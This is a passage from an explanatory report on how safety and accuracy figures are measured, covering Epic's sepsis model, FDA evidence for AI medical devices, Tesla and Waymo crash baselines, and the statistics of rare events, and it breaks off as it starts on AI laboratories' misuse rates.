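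The 60% sensitivity in the four-system study also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

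Testing a model while doctors are using it may also bias the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert could make its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but sepsis rates didn't change after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small.

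### One result per patient or one per prediction

The new version calculates a score every 15 minutes. Researchers can measure its accuracy per patient or per visit, using only the highest score, so 30 alerts for a patient without sepsis count as one false alarm. They can also measure accuracy per prediction by checking each score separately, for example against whether sepsis began within the next 12 hours.

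In the four health systems, scoring per prediction with a 12-hour limit lowered the AUC to between 0.75 and 0.85. By this measure, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. In a simulation, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

Tuttle and colleagues found a bigger difference with the same patients and the same model. Scoring per patient gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one, while scoring per prediction gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the per-patient method favours the model in several ways. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and leaves out any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it uses the highest score from the whole visit, but these visits were much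 shorter (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so there was less time for a false alarm.

In Boston, silencing lowered the AUC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off an alert too early, which silenced later, useful alerts.

Scoring per prediction can also mislead, because with a 12-hour limit, an alert 13 hours before sepsis counts as false even though a doctor might have welcomed it. A hospital that uses the score once, to put patients on a watchlist, can reasonably rely on the per-patient figures. If every high score interrupts a nurse, the per-prediction figures are closer to what staff will experience.

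### What the FDA has seen

Hospitals can test Epic's model themselves because its scores are in their own records. For many other products, buyers have little information beyond what the developer gave the FDA. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the agency's public records for 903 AI devices. The records contained a report of a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and a statement that there had been no such study for 218 (24%). For the other 180 (20%), they contained neither.

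Only 12 of the 505 studies (2.4%) were randomised. At least 193 were retrospective, meaning they used data from past patients. The true numbers could be higher, because the records didn't give the design of 259 studies. The records gave a sensitivity for only 183 of the 505 devices and an AUC for 82, often without a clear description of the patients. Even a buyer who read them usually couldn't check for spectrum bias or an enriched test set.

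Developers can submit so little because 97% of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which doesn't necessarily require testing on patients. Under this process, a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" in purpose and technology to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device with no predicate goes through the stricter De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Of the 903 devices, 22 took the De Novo route and two had premarket approval.

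The predicate may have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a long chain of products can rest on very little clinical testing. If each product in a chain were one percentage point less sensitive than its predicate, the product ten steps later would be ten points less sensitive than the first. FDA rules also allow a company to use a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered clinical trials for 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. In 28 of those trials, the main result was accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

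Three is probably an undercount. The researchers found trials mainly through links on the FDA's summary pages, some of which they couldn't open. A summary written at clearance also wouldn't include a trial that started later. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for studies of patient outcomes, but didn't look systematically for unregistered studies. But even if they missed nine out of ten such studies, only about 2% of the devices would have been tested on patient outcomes.

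### The case for lighter evidence

The small number of outcome trials doesn't show that the devices are unsafe. Many of the devices measure or highlight something on a scan that a radiologist will also look at. Researchers can answer the main question about such a device quickly, and without risk to patients, by testing it on stored scans with known diagnoses. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that manufacturers may have unpublished studies and that some of the FDA's monitoring isn't public. They also didn't compare AI with other medical devices, so the gap may not be specific to AI.

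Outcome trials are slow and expensive. Researchers have to fit the software into the daily work of several hospitals, connect it to different records systems and train the staff. By the time they finish, the developer may have replaced the version they tested. Meanwhile, patients go without a tool that might have helped them.

Hospitals don't always update, so the argument about old versions is weaker than it sounds. In August 2025, about three years after Epic released its second sepsis model, 95 health care organisations were using it and more than 100 still had the first. A trial of the first version would still have been useful to the organisations that had it.

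Lighter evidence is also harder to justify for software that prompts treatment. Tests on old records can show how accurate a sepsis alert is, but not whether doctors will act on it in time, give antibiotics to people who don't need them, or start ignoring alerts.

Hospitals can check a model without waiting for a trial by first running it silently, as Patel and colleagues recommend. The model scores real patients, but doctors can't see the results. The Massachusetts and Boston-area researchers both tested Epic's second version this way. A silent test uses the hospital's own patients, with the disease at its true prevalence, and the alerts can't influence the diagnoses. It can't measure the effect on patients' health, however, because nobody acts on the scores.

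Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in stages. Developers would test a device on past data from varied groups of patients before clearance, and on at least 500 patients in working hospitals around the time of clearance. Trials of patient outcomes, with at least 2,000 people, would follow. So even these critics would let a device onto the market before anyone had shown that it improved patients' health.

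## Baselines that shift

A medical device cleared through the 510(k) process only has to match an older device, so the comparison doesn't show that either is good. Carmakers choose their own baselines, and an easy one can make an ordinary product look very safe. A safety figure can also improve between two reports because the company changed the baseline or the way it counts. If a company updates its product but keeps adding new results to old ones, the total may describe software that nobody uses any more.

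### New Teslas and old cars

Teslas in the United States are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for the whole American fleet, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters. Ten safety researchers told Reuters that the age gap skews Tesla's comparison with the national average, because almost all carmakers have recently added features such as automatic emergency braking. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," said Koopman.

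FSD's advantage on highways therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The first row below comes from Tesla's public safety page, as quoted by Koopman, and the others from Tesla's European dossier:

| Baseline | Major collisions per million highway miles | FSD's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average American vehicle (Tesla's estimate) | 0.67 | 5.9 times |
| Oldest Teslas, without active safety features | 0.64 | 5.5 times |
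| Newer Teslas driven manually, North America | 0.21 | 1.8 times |
| Newer Teslas driven manually, Europe | 0.12 | None |

The national average is the right baseline for comparing a mile driven with FSD to a typical American mile. But for every 100 major collisions at the national rate, newer Teslas driven manually would have 30 over the same distance, and Teslas using FSD would have 17. So 70 of the 83 avoided collisions would also be avoided with FSD off.

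An owner deciding whether to switch FSD on needs the third row, because they already have the newer car. None of the four rows helps someone choosing between a new Tesla and another new car. Koopman suggests comparing FSD with a rival such as General Motors' Super Cruise, and notes that Teslas have lackluster insurance records for injury and medical claims.

The European row compares FSD on American highways with human drivers on European highways, which appear to be safer. The row contradicts the dossier's statement that FSD did better than European manual driving on every class of road, but it doesn't show that FSD is useless.

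Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. Reuters reports that the estimate assumes FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles. Some of those lives would be saved anyway as people replaced old cars with new ones of any make.

Baselines can also make a product look worse than it is. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles. That was four times Tesla's baseline rate of one minor collision per 229,000 miles and eight times a federal rate of one crash per 500,000 miles. The federal figure is close to the national rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, which counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. Counting crashed vehicles would lower the multiple from eight to about five. Even that is probably too high, since robotaxi operators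 must report bumps that human drivers often don't report.

### Which human drivers Waymo uses

Waymo measures its cars against the status quo, meaning all human drivers in the same areas, as researchers did for earlier technologies such as electronic stability control. Waymo discusses several alternatives:

| Baseline | What it would measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sober, attentive drivers | Whether the cars are safer than a careful person | Nobody records how many miles people drive in that state |
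| Taxi or ride-hailing drivers | Whether a passenger is safer than in the usual alternative | No public crash and mileage data across the same outcomes |
| Drivers of the newest cars | Whether the advantage comes from having a modern vehicle | Insurance data can provide this |

Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in other research that tests how well its cars avoid collisions. To match Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, a group of human drivers would need a crash rate less than a fifth of the local average. That seems unlikely for ride-hailing drivers, but harder to rule out for drivers who are always sober and attentive.

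The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million driverless miles with those of the overall population and of newer cars. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall population. Compared with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Vehicle age therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage in these data.

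The same figures imply that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average. These estimates are rough because of rounding, but both differences are much smaller than the threefold gap between newer Teslas and the national average. The mismatch between tow-away and airbag crashes could account for most of that gap. Dividing the national rate of 1.43 major collisions per million miles by three, as Benedetti's recalculation suggests, gives 0.48, which is close to the rate of 0.51 for newer Teslas driven manually on all roads.

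If that correction is about right, FSD's advantage on all roads is roughly 2.5 times against either baseline, before any adjustment for easier roads. Tesla's oldest cars, at 1.18 major collisions per million miles, would also crash more than twice as often as the average American vehicle, making them a poor substitute for it. So the age mismatch is real, but it may inflate Tesla's headline figure much less than the counting mismatch does.

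### Tesla's reports since 2018

Tesla's first safety report covered the third quarter of 2018. The figures from that report and from the last one based on Autopilot come from Nedelea's *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (2025). The figures in between come from InsideEVs' *Tesla Releases New Q4 Safety Report* and *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*, and from Tesla North's *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report for Q3 2022* (2023).

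| Report | System | Miles per crash with the system | U.S. average | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | Autopilot | 3.35 million | 481,000 | 7.0 |
| Q4 2018 | Autopilot | 2.91 million | 436,000 | 6.7 |
| Q2 2021 | Autopilot | 4.41 million | 484,000 | 9.1 |
| Q3 2022 | Autopilot | 6.26 million | 652,000 | 9.6 |
| Q3 2025 | Autopilot | 6.36 million | 702,000 | 9.1 |
| November 2025 | FSD | 5.11 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |
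| February 2026 | FSD | 5.3 million | 660,000 | 8.0 |

The national average rose by 35% between the reports for mid-2021 and late 2022. American drivers are unlikely to have become that much safer in 15 months, so the source or the definition probably changed. The higher average worked against Tesla, whose multiple for the third quarter of 2022 would have been almost 13 with the old one.

The January 2023 revision, which merged manual driving with and without active safety features, had the opposite effect. Over the 11 quarters for which Goodall lists both versions, Autopilot's average rate barely changed, from 27.6 to 27.0 crashes per 100 million miles. But the lowest manual rate available for comparison rose from 48.7, for driving with the safety features, to 71.3, for all manual driving. As a result, Autopilot's apparent advantage over that baseline grew from 43% to 62%.

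According to Electrek (2025), Tesla later stopped reporting for more than a year and edited its earlier data when it resumed in 2024.

The baseline for manual driving moved again in 2025. Between the first and third quarters, the distance between crashes with Autopilot fell from 7.44 million miles to 6.36 million, or 17% more crashes per mile. The distance for Teslas without Autopilot fell proportionally further, from 1.51 million miles to 993,000, the figure quoted in Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The ratio between the two distances therefore rose from 4.9 to 6.4, even though Autopilot's own record had worsened.

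Tesla lowered its claim from ten times safer than the national average to seven times in November 2025, when it removed Autopilot from the calculation. The national average had hardly moved, so the drop came from Tesla's own figures. The drop doesn't show that FSD had become less safe, because the earlier figures included Autopilot, which people used mainly on highways.

Most of the November changes were improvements. The data now covered FSD, the system the claim was about. Tesla began to separate highways from other roads, which Koopman calls a good start. It published the numbers of collisions and miles, so readers could check the division, and it again showed newer Teslas driven manually as a separate group. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) notes that the new figures cover a rolling twelve months, which removes most of the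 seasonal variation. But Tesla kept the tow-away baseline and still compared its cars with the much older national fleet.

By February 2026 the multiple had risen from 7.3 to 8.0. FSD's distance between major collisions had increased by about 4%, but the national average had also dropped, from 699,000 miles to the 660,000 that Drive Tesla Canada reported. If the average had stayed the same, the multiple would have been 7.6, so more than half of the increase came from the drop in the baseline.

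### When the reporting rules change

A company's figures can change because a regulator changed the reporting rules, even if the company's methods stayed the same. Under the federal thresholds in force since 16 June 2025, operators of driverless cars can leave out minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs, but must still report those in which their car was the striking vehicle.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet had been reporting 100 crashes a quarter, 60 in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi and 40 in which the robotaxi hit something. If 25 of the 60 fall below the new reporting threshold, the total drops to 75 and the share in which the robotaxi hit something rises from 40% to 53%, with no change in the driving. A reader could mistake the lower total for a safety improvement or the higher share for more aggressive driving.

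After its September 2025 release, Waymo stopped comparing its rate of all crashes, including those with only property damage, with human benchmarks. It concluded that the comparison was no longer possible because no human data have this lopsided threshold. Injury and airbag crashes remain reportable under both versions of the rule, so analysts can still track them across the change. The reporting form also merged two questions, about airbags in the operator's car and in the other vehicle, into one. An outsider can no longer tell from that answer alone which vehicle's airbags deployed, although Waymo's reduction is 95% for crashes that deploy its own airbags and 82% for crashes that deploy airbags in any vehicle.

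The federal reporting rule for supervised driving systems changed in June 2025 and no longer covers some tow-away crashes. A later fall in federal reports about Tesla's systems would therefore be weak evidence that those systems had improved.

### Waymo's benchmark year and cities

When Waymo opened its safety data page in September 2024, it reported 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 84% fewer airbag crashes and 48% fewer police-reported crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). The current reduction in injury crashes is 82%.

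Waymo changed both sides of the injury comparison in October 2024. Its adjustment for location raised the human benchmark by 29%, which by itself would have increased the reported reduction from 73% to 79%. But Waymo also began to count injuries of unknown severity, and a review of its records added six earlier crashes to a total of only about 18, as estimated from the published rates. These additions roughly offset the effect of the higher benchmark.

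The mix of cities has changed too. In June 2024 Phoenix accounted for 15.4 million of Waymo's 22.2 million miles, or 69%, according to The Verge Today. By June 2026 its share had fallen to 34%, and Los Angeles's had grown from 4% to 25%. This could greatly affect the overall result, because Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo's own crash rates in those cities are fairly similar, at 0.86 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 2.49 and 6.71. Moving cars from Los Angeles to San Francisco would raise the overall reduction even if they drove no better.

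So far the shifts have mostly balanced out. Weighting the June 2026 rates by the June 2024 mix of cities gives a reduction of 81% instead of 82%. Adding Atlanta also makes almost no difference. Waymo first included the city in the analysis described in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), having earlier left it out because it had driven too few miles there. Waymo had no reported crashes in Atlanta at the time, so the omission did not make its results look better.

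It is less clear which years the human data cover. Files Waymo released up to September 2025 have "2022benchmark" in their names, while its own miles run from September 2020 to the present. The 2026 announcement refers to human drivers "over the same period", so Waymo may have updated the benchmark since. A mismatch would probably have a small effect. If human drivers now had 10% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark rate, Waymo's reduction would be 80%.

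In June 2025, Waymo removed the results for police-reported crashes from its main page. They showed the smallest reduction of its three original results. Waymo explained that California's police records systematically miss crashes with only property damage. That is a fair reason, and the results remained available for download, but readers of the main page now see only the larger reductions.

### Old and new software in one total

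Waymo pools all its driverless miles, regardless of which software or hardware the cars used. It argues that dividing the record would leave too few crashes in each part, that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers often pool different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. It evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road.

The total reasonably summarizes Waymo's performance so far, but it changes slowly after a bad release. Waymo's mileage grew from 220.6 million to 271.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, so that quarter accounted for 19% of all miles. If the rate of injury crashes per mile had doubled that quarter, the reduction since 2020 would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

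The argument that there are too few crashes to publish recent rates is also weaker than it used to be. Over the 50.7 million miles driven that quarter, human drivers would have had about 191 injury crashes at the benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars would have had about 34 at their long-run average. That is enough for Waymo to publish recent injury rates next to the total, though not recent rates for rarer outcomes.

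Pooling can also hide progress. On busier town streets, FSD had 0.67 major collisions per million miles in 2024 and 0.38 in 2025. Pooling the two years gives 0.43, which is too high for the newer software. But former Tesla employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others, and that the miles between driver interventions went up and down with no consistent improvement.

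Product names can also make it unclear which version is the baseline. "FSD" covers many versions, and "the Epic sepsis model" could mean the first version or its much more accurate successor. An AI laboratory that uses its previous model as a baseline at least has to say which model it means.

### A fix after a bad quarter

Companies tend to fix things after a run of failures. But failures tend to become less frequent after an unusually bad run even if nobody fixes anything, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

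Suppose a fleet drives the same distance every quarter and averages 10 crashes. By chance, about one quarter in 20 will have 16 or more. After a quarter with 16 crashes, the company releases an update that has no effect on crashes. The next quarter will still have 10 crashes on average, and if it has exactly 10, the company can announce a fall of 38%. The arithmetic would be correct, but the company chose that baseline because its crash count was high.

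Tesla's dossier includes a similar fall in collisions with no new driving system involved. On arterial roads, the company's oldest cars had 20 major collisions in the first quarter of 2024 and five in the second, over a slightly longer distance, so the rate per mile fell 77%. Based on the other quarters, about seven collisions would be expected in the first, so chance alone doesn't explain 20. Winter weather or a recording fault may have contributed. But if Tesla had sent those cars an update in late March, the update would have appeared to make them much safer.

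Seasonal changes can also produce the same illusion. Newer Teslas driven manually had 40% fewer major collisions per highway mile in the second quarter of 2024 than in the first, and 17% fewer in the same comparison for 2025. In notes to its old reports, copied in *Article on notateslaapp*, Tesla sensibly advises comparing each quarter with the same quarter of earlier years.

A real improvement should last, and it should show up against a long-term average or a similar group that didn't get the fix. The improvement in FSD's record on busier town streets lasted. Its rate fell from 0.93 major collisions per million miles in the second quarter of 2024 to 0.49 in the third, and stayed between 0.28 and 0.51 for the next five quarters. The rate for manual driving on the same class of road hardly changed. But the largest drop came before Tesla released version 13 of the software at the end of 2024,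 so that version can't have caused it.

Tesla's European claims in 2026 were less stable. The company compared FSD with newer Teslas driven manually and reported a safety advantage of 3.5 times after 23.6 million kilometres. By late July, the figure was 5.2 times after 65 million kilometres (Thai, 2026). EVANNEX, in a blog post for Tesla drivers, described the trend as "moving in the right direction and moving quickly". Five weeks later, Benzinga (2026) reported that the figure had fallen to 4.1 times after 102 million kilometres, with 12 collisions in total.

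If the rate for manual driving stayed the same, those multiples imply about three FSD collisions by the first announcement, six by the second and 12 by the third. That would be about three collisions in the 41 million kilometres between the first two announcements and six in the next 37 million. Both the apparent improvement and the apparent decline could easily be chance. Tesla also added four countries after the first announcement.

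## How much data rare events require

Tesla's latest European figure, a 4.1-fold safety advantage for FSD, was based on 12 collisions. If the cars had driven the same distance again with the same risk, they could easily have had 8 collisions or 17, which would have made the advantage 6.2-fold or 2.9-fold, respectively. Statisticians can calculate how much a count is likely to vary by chance, and from that how much driving is needed to support a claim.

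### The Poisson distribution and the 95% range

The usual tool is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average count is m, then:

Chance of exactly k events = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. A count typically varies around its average, m, by about the square root of m, so a count of 100 typically varies by about 10%, and a count of 10,000 by about 1%. Precision therefore depends on the number of events, and a fleet can drive a billion miles and still have an imprecise rate if it recorded very few of them.

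Analysts usually report this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, explains that if researchers repeatedly collected the data and calculated the interval, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 12 collisions, the interval runs from 6.2 to 21.0. Tesla's advantage could therefore be anywhere from 2.3 to 7.9 times, even if the rate for manual driving is exactly right. Both of the company's earlier European figures, 3.5 and 5.2, are within that range.

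Crashes aren't always independent, because one icy weekend can cause many of them. Under a Poisson model, crashes are independent and the variance of the daily count equals its average. Tesla found that for newer cars driven manually on highways, the variance was 3.7 times the average, so it used a model with wider intervals to compare those cars with FSD. FSD's collisions fit the Poisson model well.

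### The rule of three

For zero events, the formula reduces to e^(−m). If the true average were 3, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. So after n miles, patients or conversations without an event, an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero. After 100 operations with no deaths, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) write that after no events in one group of patients, three in another group of the same size would be quite possible. The same limit applies to an AI laboratory that has not yet seen a catastrophic misuse of its model.

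The number is 3.7 instead of 3 for an interval with both a lower and an upper limit, which is the kind Tesla's quarterly tables use. In the first quarter of 2024, FSD had no major collisions in 3.4 million miles on arterial roads. Tesla gives an upper limit of 1.08 per million miles, well above the rate of 0.59 for newer Teslas driven manually.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a conservative estimate may backfire when later decisions depend on it, and recommends combining the data with prior knowledge. For example, a regulator that treated the upper limit as the expected crash rate would reject almost every software update in its first weeks, however safe the previous version had been.

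### Tesla's collision-free test in Europe

Tesla's European dossier includes a test in which the company's engineering drivers covered more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries, with "zero major or minor collisions observed due to FSD (Supervised) performance". The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 0.793, or about 3.8 collisions per million miles.

How impressive the clean record is depends on how many collisions ordinary drivers would have had. The table uses Tesla's own rates for its newer cars driven manually:

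| Comparison | Collisions per million miles | Expected in 793,000 miles | Chance of no collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, major only | 0.51 | 0.40 | 67% |
| North America, major and minor | 2.05 | 1.63 | 20% |
| Europe, major only | 0.28 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Europe, major and minor | 1.17 | 0.93 | 39% |

A system exactly as safe as these North American drivers would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing the test without a major collision, and about a one-in-five chance of completing it without any collision. A clean record is even less surprising at the European rates, which are the fairer comparison for a test on European roads. Tesla would have needed about 2.6 million collision-free miles to show that FSD had fewer collisions than its European customers driving manually, and about 10.5 million to show it for major collisions alone.

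The test does rule out a system several times more dangerous than those customers. But Tesla's trained operators also drove 1.95 million miles manually in the same programme and had no collisions either. Careful drivers in well-maintained test cars may be enough to explain both results.

The claim is narrower still because it covers only collisions "due to" FSD. Tesla could leave out a crash in which another driver ran into a Tesla using FSD, whereas the manual rates include crashes regardless of blame. If half of all collisions were somebody else's fault, a system as safe as North American drivers would have a clean record 44% of the time instead of 20%. One of Tesla's tables lists zero "collisions observed" without this qualification, so there may have been none of any kind. Tesla gives the distance as 993,940 miles elsewhere in the dossier, which would lower the upper limit to about 3.0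 per million miles and the 20% to 13%, but the conclusion would be the same.

A large number of tests can also come from a small amount of driving. According to Tesla's route data, its 230,000 scenario tests on fixed European routes, which produced no safety-critical events, came from 611 drives covering about 14,200 miles. Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty, so those miles contain far more hard situations than usual. But the tests are not independent, because each drive included hundreds of them on average and the drives repeated the same streets. They therefore provide less evidence than 230,000 independent tests would.

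### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than collisions. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to match or beat that rate, and did the same for injuries and crashes:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
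| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 580 million.

The second row follows from the fact that the relative error in an estimated death rate shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human drivers' rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

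For the third row, the formula is:

Miles = cars' rate × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (human rate − cars' rate)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%. The 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real improvement, at 80%. Without the 0.842, the required mileage drops to 5 billion miles, but the test would miss a real improvement half the time. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 by about 10, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. The required mileage rises steeply as the improvement shrinks, reaching 215 billion miles for an improvement of 5%.

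Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a human death rate that is exactly known and constant. The actual rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

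Waiting for proof would also have drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that releasing driverless cars earlier might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash by an unready car could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Driverless fleets have since grown far beyond the one in the RAND study. Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo's driverless total reached 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million six months later.

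The expected counts below come from the human benchmarks in Waymo's *Safety Impact* data, except for deaths, which use the 2013 national rate. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's counts and treat the benchmarks as exact:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 77% to 85% |
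| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% |
| Deaths alone | About 3 | Not reported separately | Too few to estimate |

Chance can't explain the first three results. Three serious crashes are enough to draw a conclusion because the expected number was 58, and a large difference takes much less data to detect than a small one. The size of the human sample hardly matters by comparison. Waymo shows that once the benchmark exceeds about 100 million miles, adding more human driving barely narrows the interval.

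Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes and will report them separately later. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million in the RAND table.

However, the billions of miles in that table are the distance needed to detect a small improvement. If the true death rate of driverless cars were 80% below the 2013 rate, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than human drivers. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

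Until then, the evidence about deaths is indirect. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, though a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests need no deaths on real roads, but they depend on the simulation being accurate and cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

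### More miles do not remove bias

A confidence interval covers only chance error. Bias, such as a mismatch in definitions or a difference in road types, affects every mile in the same way, so it doesn't shrink as the miles add up.

Suppose a driving system is as safe as human drivers but drives slightly easier miles, which lowers its crash count by 10%. In a small study, it might have 90 crashes where people would have had 100. The 95% interval, 72 to 111, includes 100, so the developer can't claim a difference. With a hundred times as much driving, it would have 9,000 crashes instead of 10,000, with an interval of roughly 8,800 to 9,200. The developer could then report a statistically significant safety improvement, even though the whole difference comes from the easier miles.

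Tesla's claim of seven times fewer major collisions has little chance error. With 715 collisions, the multiple would be between about 6.8 and 7.9 if chance were the only source of error. But correcting the mismatch between airbag crashes and tow-away crashes could reduce the multiple to between two and three. Tesla cites FSD's narrowing intervals as a sign of growing "statistical reliability", but they show only that chance error is shrinking.

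Waymo's interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes has the same limitation, because it assumes that exactly 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. With no correction for unreported crashes, the range would be 70% to 77%, which doesn't overlap with the first. Both ranges show a large reduction, but the uncertainty about the benchmark is greater than the uncertainty from chance.

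### Picking the best of many results

A developer with many results can choose the most flattering one. If it compares a product with people on 20 independent measures and there is no real difference on any of them, each comparison still has a 2.5% chance of making the product look significantly safer. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

Tesla's dossier covers enough quarters and road classes to show how much such a choice could change the result. In October 2025, the only month of that quarter in the data, FSD had one major collision in 29.8 million miles on arterial roads, while newer Teslas driven manually had 15 times as many per mile. On minor local roads that month, FSD's rate was 12% higher than that of the manually driven cars. Over the full ten months, FSD's rate was 69% lower on arterial roads and 40% lower on minor local roads.

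Tesla publishes all these figures and doesn't advertise the 15. It warns that quarters with one to five collisions don't show meaningful differences. It gives this warning about quarters in which FSD looks bad, but the warning applies equally to quarters in which FSD looks good. Between 2024 and 2025, the only statistically significant fall in FSD's major collision rate was on busier town streets. The falls on arterial and minor local roads could be due to chance, although significant falls in minor collisions on the same roads make a real improvement more likely.

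Waymo's results by city show how one percentage can stand for very different amounts of evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries in three cities:

| City | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Chance of none, if Waymo's cars were only as safe as people |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 10.1 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 3.6 | About 1 in 36 |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | About 1 in 7 |

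The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, while Atlanta's could easily have occurred by chance even if they were no safer. Small samples can also make a product look bad, which is a reason for caution about the Austin result in Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each result must have a p-value below 0.25%. Of the three cities, only Los Angeles would meet that threshold.

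A better remedy is to name the main outcome, the baseline and the length of the study before seeing the results, and to publish the result either way. The developer can still report other cities and quarters, but readers will know which result it chose in advance. Waymo follows part of this approach. It says it publishes its benchmarks and methods first and evaluates an outcome once an earlier power analysis indicates that a difference may be detectable. The timing depends on the expected amount of data, so Waymo has less freedom to wait for a good quarter.

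## What a laboratory's misuse rate measures

AI laboratories can collect far more data than carmakers, so chance is a smaller problem for them. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If OpenAI checked all of them and flagged one in a thousand, it would have 900,000 cases, and a count that size typically varies by only about 0.1% by chance.

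Bias is a bigger problem, because misuse is harder to recognise than a crash. A car's computer records when an airbag fires, but a question about poisons could come from a novelist or a murderer. Laboratories don't have enough staff to read every conversation, so they rely on software to pick out the suspicious ones, and the software's mistakes become part of the misuse rate.

### From a rule to a rate

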